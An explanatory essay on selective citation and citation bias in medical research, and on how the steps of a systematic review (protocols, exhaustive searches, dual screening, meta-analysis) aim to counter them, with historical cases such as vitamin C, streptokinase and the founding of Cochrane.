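# Systematic reviews as a remedy for selective citation

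## What is selective citation, and how does a systematic review try to prevent it?

In a systematic review, researchers try to find all the studies on a question, judge each one by the same written criteria, and combine the results by a method they chose in advance. Such reviews are now a standard basis for decisions about medical treatment. The *Cochrane Handbook*, the main manual for them in health care, defines a systematic review as one that "attempts to collate all empirical evidence that fits prespecified eligibility criteria". *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. In a narrative review, an older form that is still common, the author chooses and weighs studies by judgement, without a stated procedure.

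Selective citation means citing a subset of the relevant studies that does not represent the whole. Writers on a well-studied question cannot cite everything, and their choice of studies can mislead readers about the evidence. That choice may have nothing to do with findings, as when authors favour their own papers or papers by well-known colleagues. Citation bias is selective citation that depends on a study's result. It usually favours "positive" results, meaning those that support the treatment or hypothesis under test. Publication bias acts earlier, because studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Even a scrupulous author therefore chooses from an already skewed pool.

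A systematic review doesn't always include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Reviewers who search systematically may decide that the studies differ too much to pool. Anyone can also run a meta-analysis on hand-picked studies, but the precise estimate it produces will still contain the bias from how they were selected.

Selective citation doesn't require dishonesty. In the 2019 lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems describes routinely citing three twin studies that pointed to a strong genetic component. A fourth study, from 2005, found no such component. The lecturer left it out of talks for a year or two, despite knowing the result well and having collaborated with its authors.

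### How large the bias is

*Reference bias in reports of drug trials* (Gøtzsche, 1987) was probably the first statistical demonstration of selective citation in medicine. Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician, collected 244 articles on double-blind trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. In each article he identified the "new" drug, the one that seemed to be the authors' main interest. He then compared the share of positive trials among those the article cited with the share among all the trials of that drug that its authors could have known about, which he took to be those at least two years old. Suppose an article on the drug ketoprofen cites three earlier ketoprofen trials, two of them positive, and leaves out the only two others, neither of them positive. Two-thirds of the cited trials are positive, compared with two-fifths of the available trials, so Gøtzsche would count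 this as a positive selection.

He could analyse 111 articles. In 35 of them bias was impossible, because the available trials all had the same outcome. Of the other 76, 44 had a positive selection of references, meaning one that favoured the new drug, 22 had a negative selection and 10 a neutral one. If authors had ignored outcomes when choosing what to cite, positive and negative selections should have been about equally common. Instead, 67% of the selections that were not neutral were positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 78%.

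The method counts whether each reference list leaned positive or negative, but not by how much, and a third of the lists that leaned either way leaned negative. When Gøtzsche counted only trials with the same control drugs as the authors' own, the imbalance shrank to 30 positive lists against 19 negative, which chance could explain. The imbalance was clearest when authors had the most trials to choose from. With eight or more available, 23 lists leaned positive and 7 negative.

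Thirty years later there was enough research on citation bias to review it systematically. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) found 52 studies across the sciences. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Where authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported, the ratio was 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7). According to Gøtzsche's 2021 essay *Citation bias*, the same review found no relation between research quality and citations, so higher quality does not appear to explain why positive studies are cited more.

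Suppose a treatment has been tested in ten trials of equal size and quality, five favourable and five not. A fair summary would cite both groups equally. If authors cite each favourable trial 2.7 times as often as each unfavourable one, the favourable trials receive 73% of the citations (13.5 of every 18.5). At the lower ratio of 1.6, they receive 62%.

A short reference list can mislead more than those averages suggest. Suppose an author picks two of the ten trials to cite, and at each pick a given favourable trial is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a given unfavourable one. About half of such authors will cite two favourable trials, and about 6% will cite two unfavourable ones. Without bias, each figure would be 22%.

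Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, used 227 meta-analyses covering 1,523 trials to check how many of the earlier trials on the same question each trial report had cited. The median report cited 21% of them. Among trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, and it did not rise as the number of citable trials grew. Robinson told Medical Xpress (2011) that this was like deciding a criminal trial on the word of one witness and ignoring the other 12.

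These figures measure neglect of earlier work, not citation bias as such, and some trialists may have known about studies they did not cite. Citation habits have since improved. Among trials that had at least one earlier Cochrane review available to cite, Jia and colleagues found that the share citing any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% in 2020–21.

Overlooking earlier trials can lead to unnecessary research even when all the results agree. Gøtzsche's essay describes a 2005 analysis by Fergusson and colleagues of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery. They added the trials to a running meta-analysis one at a time, in date order. By the twelfth trial, the estimate had settled, showing that aprotinin cut the odds of needing a transfusion to about a quarter. Researchers kept testing it. The median report cited 20% of the earlier trials, and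 only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest one, which had 1,784 patients and was 28 times the size of the median trial.

Citation bias appears even among trials that any specialist would know, such as those of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* (Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones, 2016) counted citations to eight trials of one such drug, alteplase. The two positive trials averaged 333 citations a year each, the four neutral ones 96, and the two that stopped early over safety concerns 35. The positive trials enrolled 21% of all the participants but received 60% of the citations. A raw count doesn't separate approval from criticism, though, so some of those citations may come from critics.

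Selective citation of one side does not show that the neglected side is right. Ravnskov (1992), in *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease*, examined 22 trials and found that those their directors considered supportive were cited almost six times as often as the rest. He also concluded that lowering cholesterol does not reduce mortality and is unlikely to prevent heart disease. But in a large Scandinavian trial published two years later, *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994), fewer patients died on the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin than on placebo. Ravnskov's citation count can be sound even though his medical conclusion did not hold up.

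### How a claim gains authority through citation

Averages do not show what happens as biased citations accumulate. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the literature. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are injured by it. β amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them, and described three distortions.

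Citations to the ten papers with the main experimental data were biased. Four of the papers supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the group. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so citing authors seem to have been avoiding the findings rather than the researchers.

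Amplification is Greenberg's name for supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as review articles. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 two-step chains from a paper to an experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in the network grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were 28 critical chains. A single review article was part of 63% of all the chains.

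Greenberg's third category, invention, covers several ways in which citation makes an unproven claim look like fact. Some authors stated as established that β amyloid appears before other damage to the muscle, but cited papers that had only hypothesized this. Nine of the 37 citations supporting the idea were to papers that did not address it. Other authors cited a study as confirming the claim when it had found no amyloid in three of its five patients. Three such citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation chains over ten years.

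To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence then available. He measured each paper's authority from the pattern of links, much as a search engine ranks web pages. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

Greenberg's study covers only one claim in a small specialty, and coding the papers took interpretation; a colleague checked 17% of the coding. The study shows how selective citation can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is. Greenberg also points out that many later authors may never have heard of the critical papers, since no review article mentioned them. A similar pattern appeared among studies of surgery to remove bowel-cancer deposits from the lungs, where, according to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, an article questioning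 the operation received only two citations.

### Where the bias is weak, reversed or disputed

Studies do not always find citation bias. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) reports that of 52 studies gathered by Duyx and colleagues, 29 found it, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. *Positive results receive more citations, but only in some disciplines* (Fanelli, 2013) found that positive results received 32% more citations on average, though the advantage varied across fields.

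Sometimes citation is clearly selective but has little to do with results. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, the same Dutch group (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examined 36 articles on whether chlorinated pools cause childhood asthma. Articles with an author in common had about five times the odds of citing each other. Articles that supported the idea that pools cause asthma received 42% of their possible citations, against 32% for those that did not, but this difference was not consistent across analyses. In the bisphenol A literature, too, self-citation and the authors' standing predicted citation much better than the result did.

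Selective citation can also favour unsupportive trials or lower estimates. Gøtzsche's essay cites a 1995 study of the pneumococcal vaccine literature, which found that unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. Nearly all the recent trials were unsupportive, so authors may just have preferred newer work. In climate economics, *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* reports signs that authors prefer to cite lower estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, perhaps because this makes their own figures look more novel.

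Jannot and colleagues posed the most serious challenge in 2013. In a sample of 458 articles on medical treatments, they found that studies with statistically significant results received 2.14 times as many citations as the others. After they adjusted for journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, the ratio fell to 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.51, which is compatible with no bias.

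Analysts should adjust for a confounder, which is a common cause of two things. Adjusting for a mediator, which is a link in the causal chain between them, removes part of the effect the analyst set out to measure. The journal is a mediator if editors prefer positive results and authors prefer to cite prestigious journals, because a positive result then leads to a better journal, which leads to more citations. Misemer and colleagues declined to adjust their stroke figures for this reason. Gøtzsche calls adjusting for the journal wrong, and notes that Jannot and colleagues were themselves aware of the problem.

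Large, careful trials may, however, be more likely both to reach a clear result and to appear in a leading journal, and to that extent impact factor is a proxy for quality. The adjusted figure also suggests that many authors choose what to cite by the journal's name rather than the finding. Whatever their motive, someone who learns about a treatment from other people's reference lists still sees each significant study cited about twice as often as each nonsignificant one.

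### What each step of a systematic review is meant to block

A systematic review replaces the author's private choice of which studies to cite with a series of recorded decisions, made as far as possible before anyone knows how they will affect the conclusion.

A systematic review starts with a question narrow enough to determine which studies are relevant. The question specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. If it is vague, an author can drift towards whichever version suits the studies that support their view.

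Reviewers write a protocol, or plan, before they know the review's results. It includes the inclusion criteria, the rules for which studies to include, such as only randomised trials in adults. Setting these criteria in advance is meant to stop reviewers from finding a reason to leave out a study because they dislike its findings. A protocol also limits what statisticians call analyst degrees of freedom, the many defensible choices that can change a review's result.

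A systematic review's search directly counters citation bias because it does not depend on what earlier authors chose to cite. Misemer and colleagues took their stroke trials from a 2014 Cochrane review. The reviewers had searched two large databases, a specialist trial register and conference proceedings, read reference lists, and written to drug companies and researchers. Reference lists are a useful supplement, but a search that relied on them would have the same bias they do.

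Librarians judge a search by its recall, the share of all relevant studies that it finds, and its precision, the share of retrieved records that are relevant. Reviewers usually accept lower precision to get higher recall. Urlings and colleagues searched this way for their bisphenol A study and retrieved 3,412 records to end up with 169 publications, a precision of 5%. Even a broad search can miss relevant studies. Gøtzsche complains that the 2017 review of citation bias overlooked his 1987 article, although one of the review's search terms retrieves it from PubMed.

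Two people then normally screen the records independently against the inclusion criteria, and a third settles disagreements, so that one person can't exclude a study because of their own leanings. The degree to which the independent screeners agree, called inter-rater reliability, helps show how clear the criteria were.

During data extraction, the reviewers use a fixed form to record the same items from every study, such as the number of patients and the result for the chosen outcome. This makes it harder to cite a study but leave out the results that don't fit the author's argument, as some papers did in Greenberg's network.

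The reviewers then appraise each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct may have distorted its result. Without fixed criteria, they may scrutinize unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. The language researcher with the forgotten twin study, for example, eventually found a plausible explanation for its odd result, but admitted to re-examining the study only because it conflicted with the others. Applying the same criteria to every study means that those with welcome results get the same scrutiny.

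In the synthesis, a basic meta-analysis combines the studies by taking a weighted average of their estimates. Each study's weight is one divided by the variance of its estimate, so studies with less statistical noise, usually the larger ones, count for more. How often a study has been cited does not affect its weight. The largest of the eight alteplase trials, which was neutral, enrolled 45% of all the participants but received only about 9% of the yearly citations. In a meta-analysis, its weight would be roughly in proportion to its size. Many reviewers then rate how much confidence the whole body of evidence deserves, usually on a scale called GRADE.

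The report lists the search terms, the studies included and the reasons for excluding others. A reader who suspects that an inconvenient study was left out can look for it and see which rule excluded it, which a narrative review does not allow. The list is only complete up to the date of the search, so some teams keep a living review, which they continually update by searching for new studies.

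## Why did medicine stop relying on expert reviews?

Social scientists worked out most of these steps before doctors adopted them. In 1971 Richard Light and Paul Smith argued in the *Harvard Educational Review* that researchers could answer some questions only by analysing why related studies differed, and that the usual informal review was too undisciplined to do this. The number of studies soon made the problem hard to ignore. *A Brief History of Research Synthesis* (Chalmers, Hedges and Cooper, 2002) reports that by the mid-1970s American reviewers faced 725 estimates of how class size affects achievement and 833 tests of whether psychotherapy works. Gene Glass, who worked on both questions, coined the term "meta-analysis" in 1976.

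Reviewers who have a formula for pooling studies still need to decide which studies to pool. In 1980 Jackson examined 36 review articles from prestigious social science journals, concluded that their authors had given little thought to method, and proposed that reviewers carry out tasks like those of primary research. Two years later Cooper divided a review into five stages: formulating the problem, searching for studies, judging their quality, analysing them and presenting the results. Light and Pillemer's 1984 book *Summing Up* ended with ten questions that a reviewer should answer for readers, including how the studies were selected and whether there was publication bias. Medicine took from this work the idea that a review is itself research, with methods that other people can check.

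### Why pooling came first

Methods for reducing chance error are much older than methods for reducing bias. In 1904 the statistician Karl Pearson averaged correlations from 11 sets of data on a typhoid vaccine, mostly from soldiers. In 1932 Ronald Fisher published a way to combine p-values from independent tests of the same hypothesis. A p-value is the probability, if the treatment does nothing, of getting a result at least as favourable as the one observed. Fisher's method adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the treatment does nothing, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per study, which gives a single p-value for all the studies.

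Suppose a reviewer combines four trials that each have a p-value of 0.1, so that none is convincing alone. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.018, which most researchers would call significant. But suppose the reviewer left out four other trials with p-values of 0.9, which lean just as far the other way. The combined p-value for all eight trials is 0.26, so the selection of trials can change the conclusion even when the arithmetic is correct.

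Some critics attacked the statistics of meta-analysis. The psychologist Hans Eysenck called it "mega-silliness" in 1978. Iain Chalmers and colleagues complain that such critics did not appreciate the need to control bias in reviews, whether or not reviewers pool the results. This is partly why "systematic review" and "meta-analysis" became separate terms.

### Auditing the experts

Medical editors used to judge a review mostly by who wrote it. Edward Huth edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a leading American journal, from 1971 to 1990. He recalls in *The move toward setting scientific standards for the content of medical review articles* (Huth, 2008) that editors saw no need to question experts about their methods. When he was associate editor, the journal asked a famous specialist to assess a review of blood flow in the brain. The specialist advised against even considering it, because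 he had never heard of the author. A more eminent journal then published the review, and it became widely cited.

Cynthia Mulrow, a young physician in Texas, grew suspicious of the dogmatic overviews that experts gave at hospital lectures. She adapted eight criteria from Light and Pillemer's ten questions in the social science literature. In *The medical review article* (Mulrow, 1987), she applied them to 50 reviews published in four major medical journals between June 1985 and June 1986. Seventeen reviews met three of the criteria, 32 met four or five, and one met six. Forty had a clear purpose and 37 had clear conclusions, but only one clearly specified how its author had identified, selected and validated the evidence.

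Huth at first rejected Mulrow's paper. He can't recall why, but admits that he probably shared other editors' faith in experts. He eventually published it with an editorial saying that editors were partly to blame.

Andrew Oxman had been working on the same problem. According to Mulrow, he submitted a similar study to *Annals* a few months after it had accepted hers, and the journal did not publish it. In 1988 Oxman and Gordon Guyatt, also drawing on the social scientists, published guidelines for readers of medical reviews. They told readers to check, for example, whether a review was based on a comprehensive search and used explicit rules to decide which studies to include.

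The audits did not change practice quickly. *The medical review article revisited* (McAlister, Clark and colleagues, 1999), which Mulrow co-wrote, assessed all 158 reviews of clinical topics that six general medical journals published in 1996. Two reviews met all ten criteria, and the median review met one. Fewer than a quarter described how they identified, evaluated or integrated the evidence. Of the 111 that recommended treatments, 45% cited randomised trials in support. The journals and criteria differed from those in Mulrow's 1987 paper, so the scores do not show whether reviews had improved or worsened. But a decade after that paper, most medical reviews were still narrative reviews.

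Both audits measured what authors reported. An expert may search carefully without describing the search, or reach the right answer without searching at all. The audits showed that readers had no way to tell a careful review from a careless one, but they did not test whether the two kinds reach different conclusions.

### Vitamin C and the common cold

The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, became the standard example of an expert who chose his evidence selectively. In a 1970 book he argued that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and make them milder. A year later he published one of the first meta-analyses in medicine, using Fisher's method to combine four placebo-controlled trials. The p-value for total days of illness was 0.000022. In *Ascorbic Acid and the Common Cold*, a manuscript defending the book, he wrote that every study he discussed had found more protection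 from vitamin C than from placebo.

Pauling based his estimate of the benefit's size on a single trial of 279 schoolchildren at a Swiss ski camp. Children who took 1 gram of vitamin C a day had 45% fewer colds and 61% fewer days of illness than those on placebo. Harri Hemilä, who has studied vitamin C and colds for decades, accepts that the trial was technically good. But in *Pauling's meta-analyses (1971a,b)*, Hemilä (2012) says that Pauling was wrong to extend its result from children exercising in the cold to people in general.

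Paul Knipschild and his colleagues at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands searched for all the evidence. For *Vitamin C and the common cold* (Kleijnen, ter Riet and Knipschild, 1989), they looked through a printed index of medical journals, followed up the references in every article they found, and checked the result with a computer search. They found 61 trials. About half of the publications on their list had appeared before 1970, so Pauling's four trials came from a much larger literature.

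They then scored each trial out of 12 for quality, giving the most weight to randomisation and blinding. None of the trials from before 1970 scored well, and these included every trial in Pauling's meta-analysis. Eleven trials scored at least eight points. Only one of these found that vitamin C prevented colds, and the effect was small. Seven found that it made colds slightly shorter or milder, by roughly 10% or more, and four found no such benefit.

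Greenhalgh (1997), in *Papers that summarise other papers*, used the case to teach doctors why systematic reviews matter. Greenhalgh wrote that Pauling had quoted selectively, and that the systematic search found one or two trials strongly suggesting that vitamin C could prevent colds and far more showing no benefit. This account is fair on prevention, but it leaves out the seven good trials in which colds were shorter or milder.

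Hemilä found worse omissions in the reviews that had convinced doctors Pauling was wrong. In the most influential, *Effects of Ascorbic Acid on the Common Cold* (Chalmers, 1975), the American physician Thomas Chalmers accused Pauling of leaving out a study that was "entirely negative". Chalmers pooled eight trials and calculated that vitamin C shortened colds by 0.11 days, with a standard error of 0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. According to *Vitamin C Can Shorten the Length of Stay in the ICU*, the American Medical Association relied entirely on this review in 1987 when it declared that there was no reliable evidence for large doses.

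Hemilä (1996), in *Vitamin C Supplementation and Common Cold Symptoms*, reports that some of Chalmers's figures did not match those in the original trials. Chalmers had also included a study that gave at most 0.05 grams a day, a small fraction of the dose Pauling recommended. With the errors corrected and only doses of at least 1 gram counted, colds were 0.93 days shorter (standard error 0.22). A minimum dose is a reasonable inclusion criterion, but together with the corrections it changed the estimate more than eightfold. Neither Pauling nor Chalmers had published a protocol, so readers could not tell whether they had chosen their rules before or after seeing the results.

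Hemilä's rebuttal has its own weakness. He shows that a 1986 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrongly described the benefit in a group of trials as not statistically significant, because each trial had a significant benefit on at least one outcome. But a trial that measures several outcomes has several chances to produce a significant result. For one of these trials, the result Hemilä lists is the intensity of symptoms among girls only.

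Later evidence suggests that vitamin C has a modest effect. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* summarises a 2013 Cochrane review, co-written by Hemilä, which found that regular vitamin C shortened colds by 7.7% in adults and 14.2% in children. The Dutch group had found a similar effect in 1989. Pauling had greatly overestimated the benefit, and his best-known critics had dismissed a small benefit that was probably real.

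### What the trials already showed

The vitamin C dispute was over a few hours of cold symptoms. Reformers found a more serious case in heart attack treatment, where bad reviews could lead to deaths. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery supplying the heart, and thrombolytic drugs such as streptokinase dissolve clots. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase for heart attacks. Many were too small to show on their own whether the drug saved lives.

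In 1992 Joseph Lau, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues showed what doctors could have learned by pooling the trials as they appeared. Their method, cumulative meta-analysis, works as follows:

1. Put the trials in order of date.
2. Pool the first two, using the same weights as in an ordinary meta-analysis.
3. Add the next trial and calculate the pooled estimate and its confidence interval again.
4. Repeat until the last trial, and note when the confidence interval first excludes "no effect".

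The interval narrows as trials accumulate, because the standard error of the pooled estimate is one divided by the square root of the summed weights. Suppose each trial of a drug finds an odds ratio for death of 0.78, meaning the odds of dying are 22% lower with the drug. Each trial is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.40, so any one of them is compatible with a large benefit or with serious harm. After four such trials, the pooled interval runs from 0.58 to 1.05, which still includes no effect (an odds ratio of 1). After six, it runs from 0.61 to 0.99, so the pooled result is statistically significant even though no single trial's result is.

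For streptokinase, this happened in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. According to *Redundant trials can be prevented*, researchers then enrolled 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which had little or no effect on the estimate.

That does not prove that the later trials were a waste. Each new analysis is another chance for a false alarm. If a drug does nothing and researchers test the pooled result at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal-sized trials, they have about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" effect at some point. *Flogging dead horses* describes a correction proposed in 1997, a stricter threshold that allows for the repeated tests. Small trials can also be biased in the same direction. Another meta-analysis seemed to show that intravenous magnesium helped heart attack patients, until a trial of 58,000 people found no benefit. The streptokinase result held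 up, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1973.

### Late advice and selective advice

Elliott Antman, Lau, Thomas Chalmers and others then went through 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters on heart attacks and compared the experts' recommendations with cumulative meta-analyses of the trials. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published their paper in July 1992, two weeks before Lau's appeared elsewhere.

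Expert recommendations lagged years behind the trial evidence, according to the main findings quoted by Rennie and Chalmers (2009) in *Exposing the dangers to patients of medical reviews and textbooks that ignore scientific principles*. More than half of the experts did not recommend thrombolytic drugs, even for specific patients, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked. Seven years after the pooled evidence had established a reduction in deaths of about 20%, 14 reviews still did not mention the drugs or described them as experimental. Most experts took ten years to recommend antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which help to stop clots forming. Experts also kept recommending some treatments long after trials had shown them to be harmful. In the pooled trials, one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths.

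Rennie handled the paper as a deputy editor of JAMA, and his co-author, Iain Chalmers, used it to promote the Cochrane Collaboration, so neither is a neutral historian. But they acknowledge that the paper's history was messy. Thomas Chalmers had led JAMA's editors to believe that the companion paper was going to a specialised statistical journal, but it came out in JAMA's main rival.

The 13-year delay is a different fault from selective citation. Citation bias usually favours positive results, so it should have led experts to recommend a life-saving drug sooner. They may not have known about the early trials, or may have thought them too small to act on, especially since thrombolytic drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. Antman's comparison shows that the experts' advice was late, but doesn't explain why. Pauling made nearly the opposite mistake by acting quickly on a few favourable trials.

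The two faults need different remedies. An explicit search and inclusion criteria make it harder to select convenient studies, but a systematic review that nobody updates will go out of date like a textbook chapter. Even a good synthesis may go unused. The first published meta-analysis of antiplatelet drugs appeared six years before most of the experts recommended them.

### From Oxford to the Cochrane Collaboration

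In 1979 Archie Cochrane, a British epidemiologist, complained that the medical profession had never organised a critical summary of all relevant randomised trials, arranged by specialty and updated periodically. Iain Chalmers and an international group coordinated from Oxford set out to produce one for pregnancy and childbirth. They tried to find every controlled trial and prepared hundreds of systematic reviews, which they published in 1989 as *Effective Care in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, a two-volume book of 1,500 pages. Cochrane's use of the term "systematic review" in the foreword helped to popularise it.

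The group also published its reviews electronically from 1988, so it could revise a review when a new trial appeared or a reader found a mistake, without waiting for another edition of the book.

Britain's National Health Service launched a research programme in 1991 that gave early support to systematic reviews. The UK Cochrane Centre opened at the end of 1992, and the Cochrane Collaboration followed in 1993 as an international non-profit network to prepare and maintain reviews across all of health care. Volunteers did much of the work, and the spread of personal computers and the internet made it cheap for them to collaborate. A sister organisation for social policy and education, the Campbell Collaboration, followed a few years later.

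Antman's findings featured heavily in the case for the new organisation. When a House of Lords committee on medical research called Iain Chalmers as a witness, he told its members about the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine*. Its 1987 edition had said that the benefits of thrombolysis were not established, five years after a systematic review had shown that it reduced deaths. In February 1995 the *Sunday Times* reported this on its front page under the headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated ...". The textbook's editors defended traditional textbooks in the *Lancet*.

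During the 1990s the British and Dutch Medical Research Councils also started to require a systematic review of existing studies before they would consider paying for a new one, and Danish ethics committees began asking researchers to show from such reviews that a proposed study was necessary. But in 2009 Rennie and Chalmers wrote that no organisation, including Cochrane, had solved the problem of keeping the reviews up to date.

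## How complete is an exhaustive search?

The founders of the Cochrane Collaboration wanted reviewers to find every relevant trial. Under Cochrane's current standards, which are slightly more modest, reviewers should aim for the highest recall they can get with reasonable precision. How much a search misses depends on how the searcher builds it.

### Building the search

A searcher divides the question into concepts, then lists the words that authors might use for each one. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019), in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, looked for studies of whether diesel exhaust causes bladder cancer. A slightly shortened version of one of their searches reads:

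diesel AND (exhaust OR emissions OR exposure) AND (cancer OR carcino\* OR tumo\*) AND (bladder OR urinary OR transitional)

The Boolean operator OR joins synonyms, so a record needs only one of the words inside a bracket, while AND joins concepts, so a record must match all of them. The asterisk stands for any ending, so carcino\* finds "carcinoma" and "carcinogenic", and tumo\* finds "tumour" and "tumor". The search includes "transitional" because most bladder cancers start in transitional cells.

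Each extra concept that a search requires is another chance to miss a relevant study. If the terms for each of three concepts match 95% of the relevant papers, and the misses are independent, the whole search finds about 86%.

Most databases search an article's title, abstract and keywords but not its full text. Searchers add subject headings to find papers that use unexpected words. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label the articles in its main database, MEDLINE, with terms from a fixed list called the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Searchers can "explode" a heading, such as the one for cancer, to also find articles labelled with particular cancers. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) recommends using both headings and ordinary words, because indexers sometimes overlook a topic and the newest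 articles have no headings yet.

The searcher then rewrites the search to fit the rules of other databases, usually Embase, a commercial database strong on drug research, and CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of controlled trials. Many teams add Web of Science, which covers all the sciences, or Google Scholar. Google Scholar limits searches to 256 characters, so a searcher with a long list of synonyms has to drop some, and it shows only the first 1,000 results.

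Databases contain mostly journal articles, so reviewers also look elsewhere. Trial registers list trials when they start, including some whose results never appear. Grey literature is material that commercial publishers do not issue, such as theses and conference abstracts. Many studies are reported only in a conference abstract. According to *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?*, researchers publish in full only 37% of the studies they present at conferences, and 60% of the randomised trials. Reviewers also read the reference lists of the studies they find, and write to their authors to ask about other studies.

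*Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 60 Cochrane reviews. The reviewers had used a median of six sources besides MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, and 13% of the 2,080 references they included were not journal articles.

### Why reviewers read so many irrelevant records

As formulas, recall and precision are:

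recall = relevant studies retrieved ÷ all relevant studies

precision = relevant studies retrieved ÷ all records retrieved

One divided by the precision is the "number needed to read", the number of records a screener reads for each relevant one.

In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017) calculated these measures for 58 published reviews. Wichor Bramer, an information specialist at a Rotterdam hospital, had run all the searches and kept the results from each database. Embase and MEDLINE together returned 100,444 records, including 1,621 of the 1,746 relevant references found in any of the databases. Searching Web of Science and Google Scholar as well added 95 relevant references and nearly 25,000 records, or about 260 records for each reference gained. With all four databases, precision was 1.4%, so a screener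 had to read 73 records to find one relevant study.

Reviewers accept many irrelevant search results to avoid missing relevant studies. A screener can reject most irrelevant records after a glance at the abstract, but nobody can appraise or pool a study that the search missed. A doctor with a patient waiting would instead accept missing some studies to find a few relevant papers quickly.

### How much a good search finds

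Embase and MEDLINE together reached 95% recall in only 48% of the reviews that Bramer and colleagues studied. The four databases together found every included reference in 72% of the reviews (a table in the same paper gives 74%). The team then checked which databases were searched for 200 other recent reviews, and estimated that 60% of published reviews fall short of 95% recall. That estimate assumes that other people's searches work as well as Bramer's.

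A search can miss studies that are in the database. Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016), in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*, found that Embase and MEDLINE contained 97.5% of the 4,795 references in those reviews, but Bramer's searches of the two databases retrieved 81.6%. In the worst case, the searches retrieved 43% of a review's references.

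Some studies of search methods confuse the share of relevant studies that databases contain with the share that a search finds. Justesen, Freyberg and Schultz (2021), in *Database selection and data gathering methods in systematic reviews of qualitative research*, report a recall of 98.8% for three databases in diabetes research. But they looked up each known study individually, starting with its title, so 98.8% is the share the databases contain, and a reviewer who doesn't yet know the titles will find fewer.

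Bramer's recall figures are upper limits. JBI, which publishes a manual for reviewers, defines recall as a share of all the relevant articles in existence, but nobody can count those. The 2017 study instead divided by the number of included references that at least one database search had found. This calculation omits another 84 references that reviewers found in other ways and included in the 58 reviews. Counting them reduces the recall of the four databases from 98.3% to 93.8%. Studies that nobody found are still missing from the denominator, so true recall is unknown.

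### Mistakes in searching and screening

Many searchers are less expert than Bramer. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues checked the searches that 137 systematic reviews from January 2018 had used in PubMed, the free website for searching MEDLINE. They found that 92.7% of the searches contained an error and 78.1% contained one that reduces recall. More than half lacked synonyms, about half lacked variant forms of a word, and 22% lacked a relevant subject heading. Some errors came from PubMed's less obvious rules. For example, a searcher who enters hypertens\* as a subject heading to catch several headings gets only "hypertension". An earlier study of Cochrane reviews found errors in 90.5% of searches.

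These percentages show how many searches had errors, not how many studies the searches missed. A search that omits a synonym can still find every relevant paper if each one uses another word on the list, and Salvador-Oliván and colleagues did not check how many relevant studies each review had missed. They could also check only searches reported in full, and had to exclude another 216 reviews that lacked a usable PubMed search. Projects such as REPRISE, which repeats published reviews, face the same problem.

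After the search, screeners decide from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, one person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two people screening independently missed 3% (cited in Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022, *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*).

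If two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, and a paper went forward whenever either of them chose it, they would miss about 2% (13% of 13%). The trial's slightly higher figure could be due to chance, but some abstracts mislead both screeners. In one orthopaedic review that Affengruber and colleagues describe, pairs of screeners wrongly rejected 11 of 134 relevant publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The reviewers recovered all 11 by checking reference lists.

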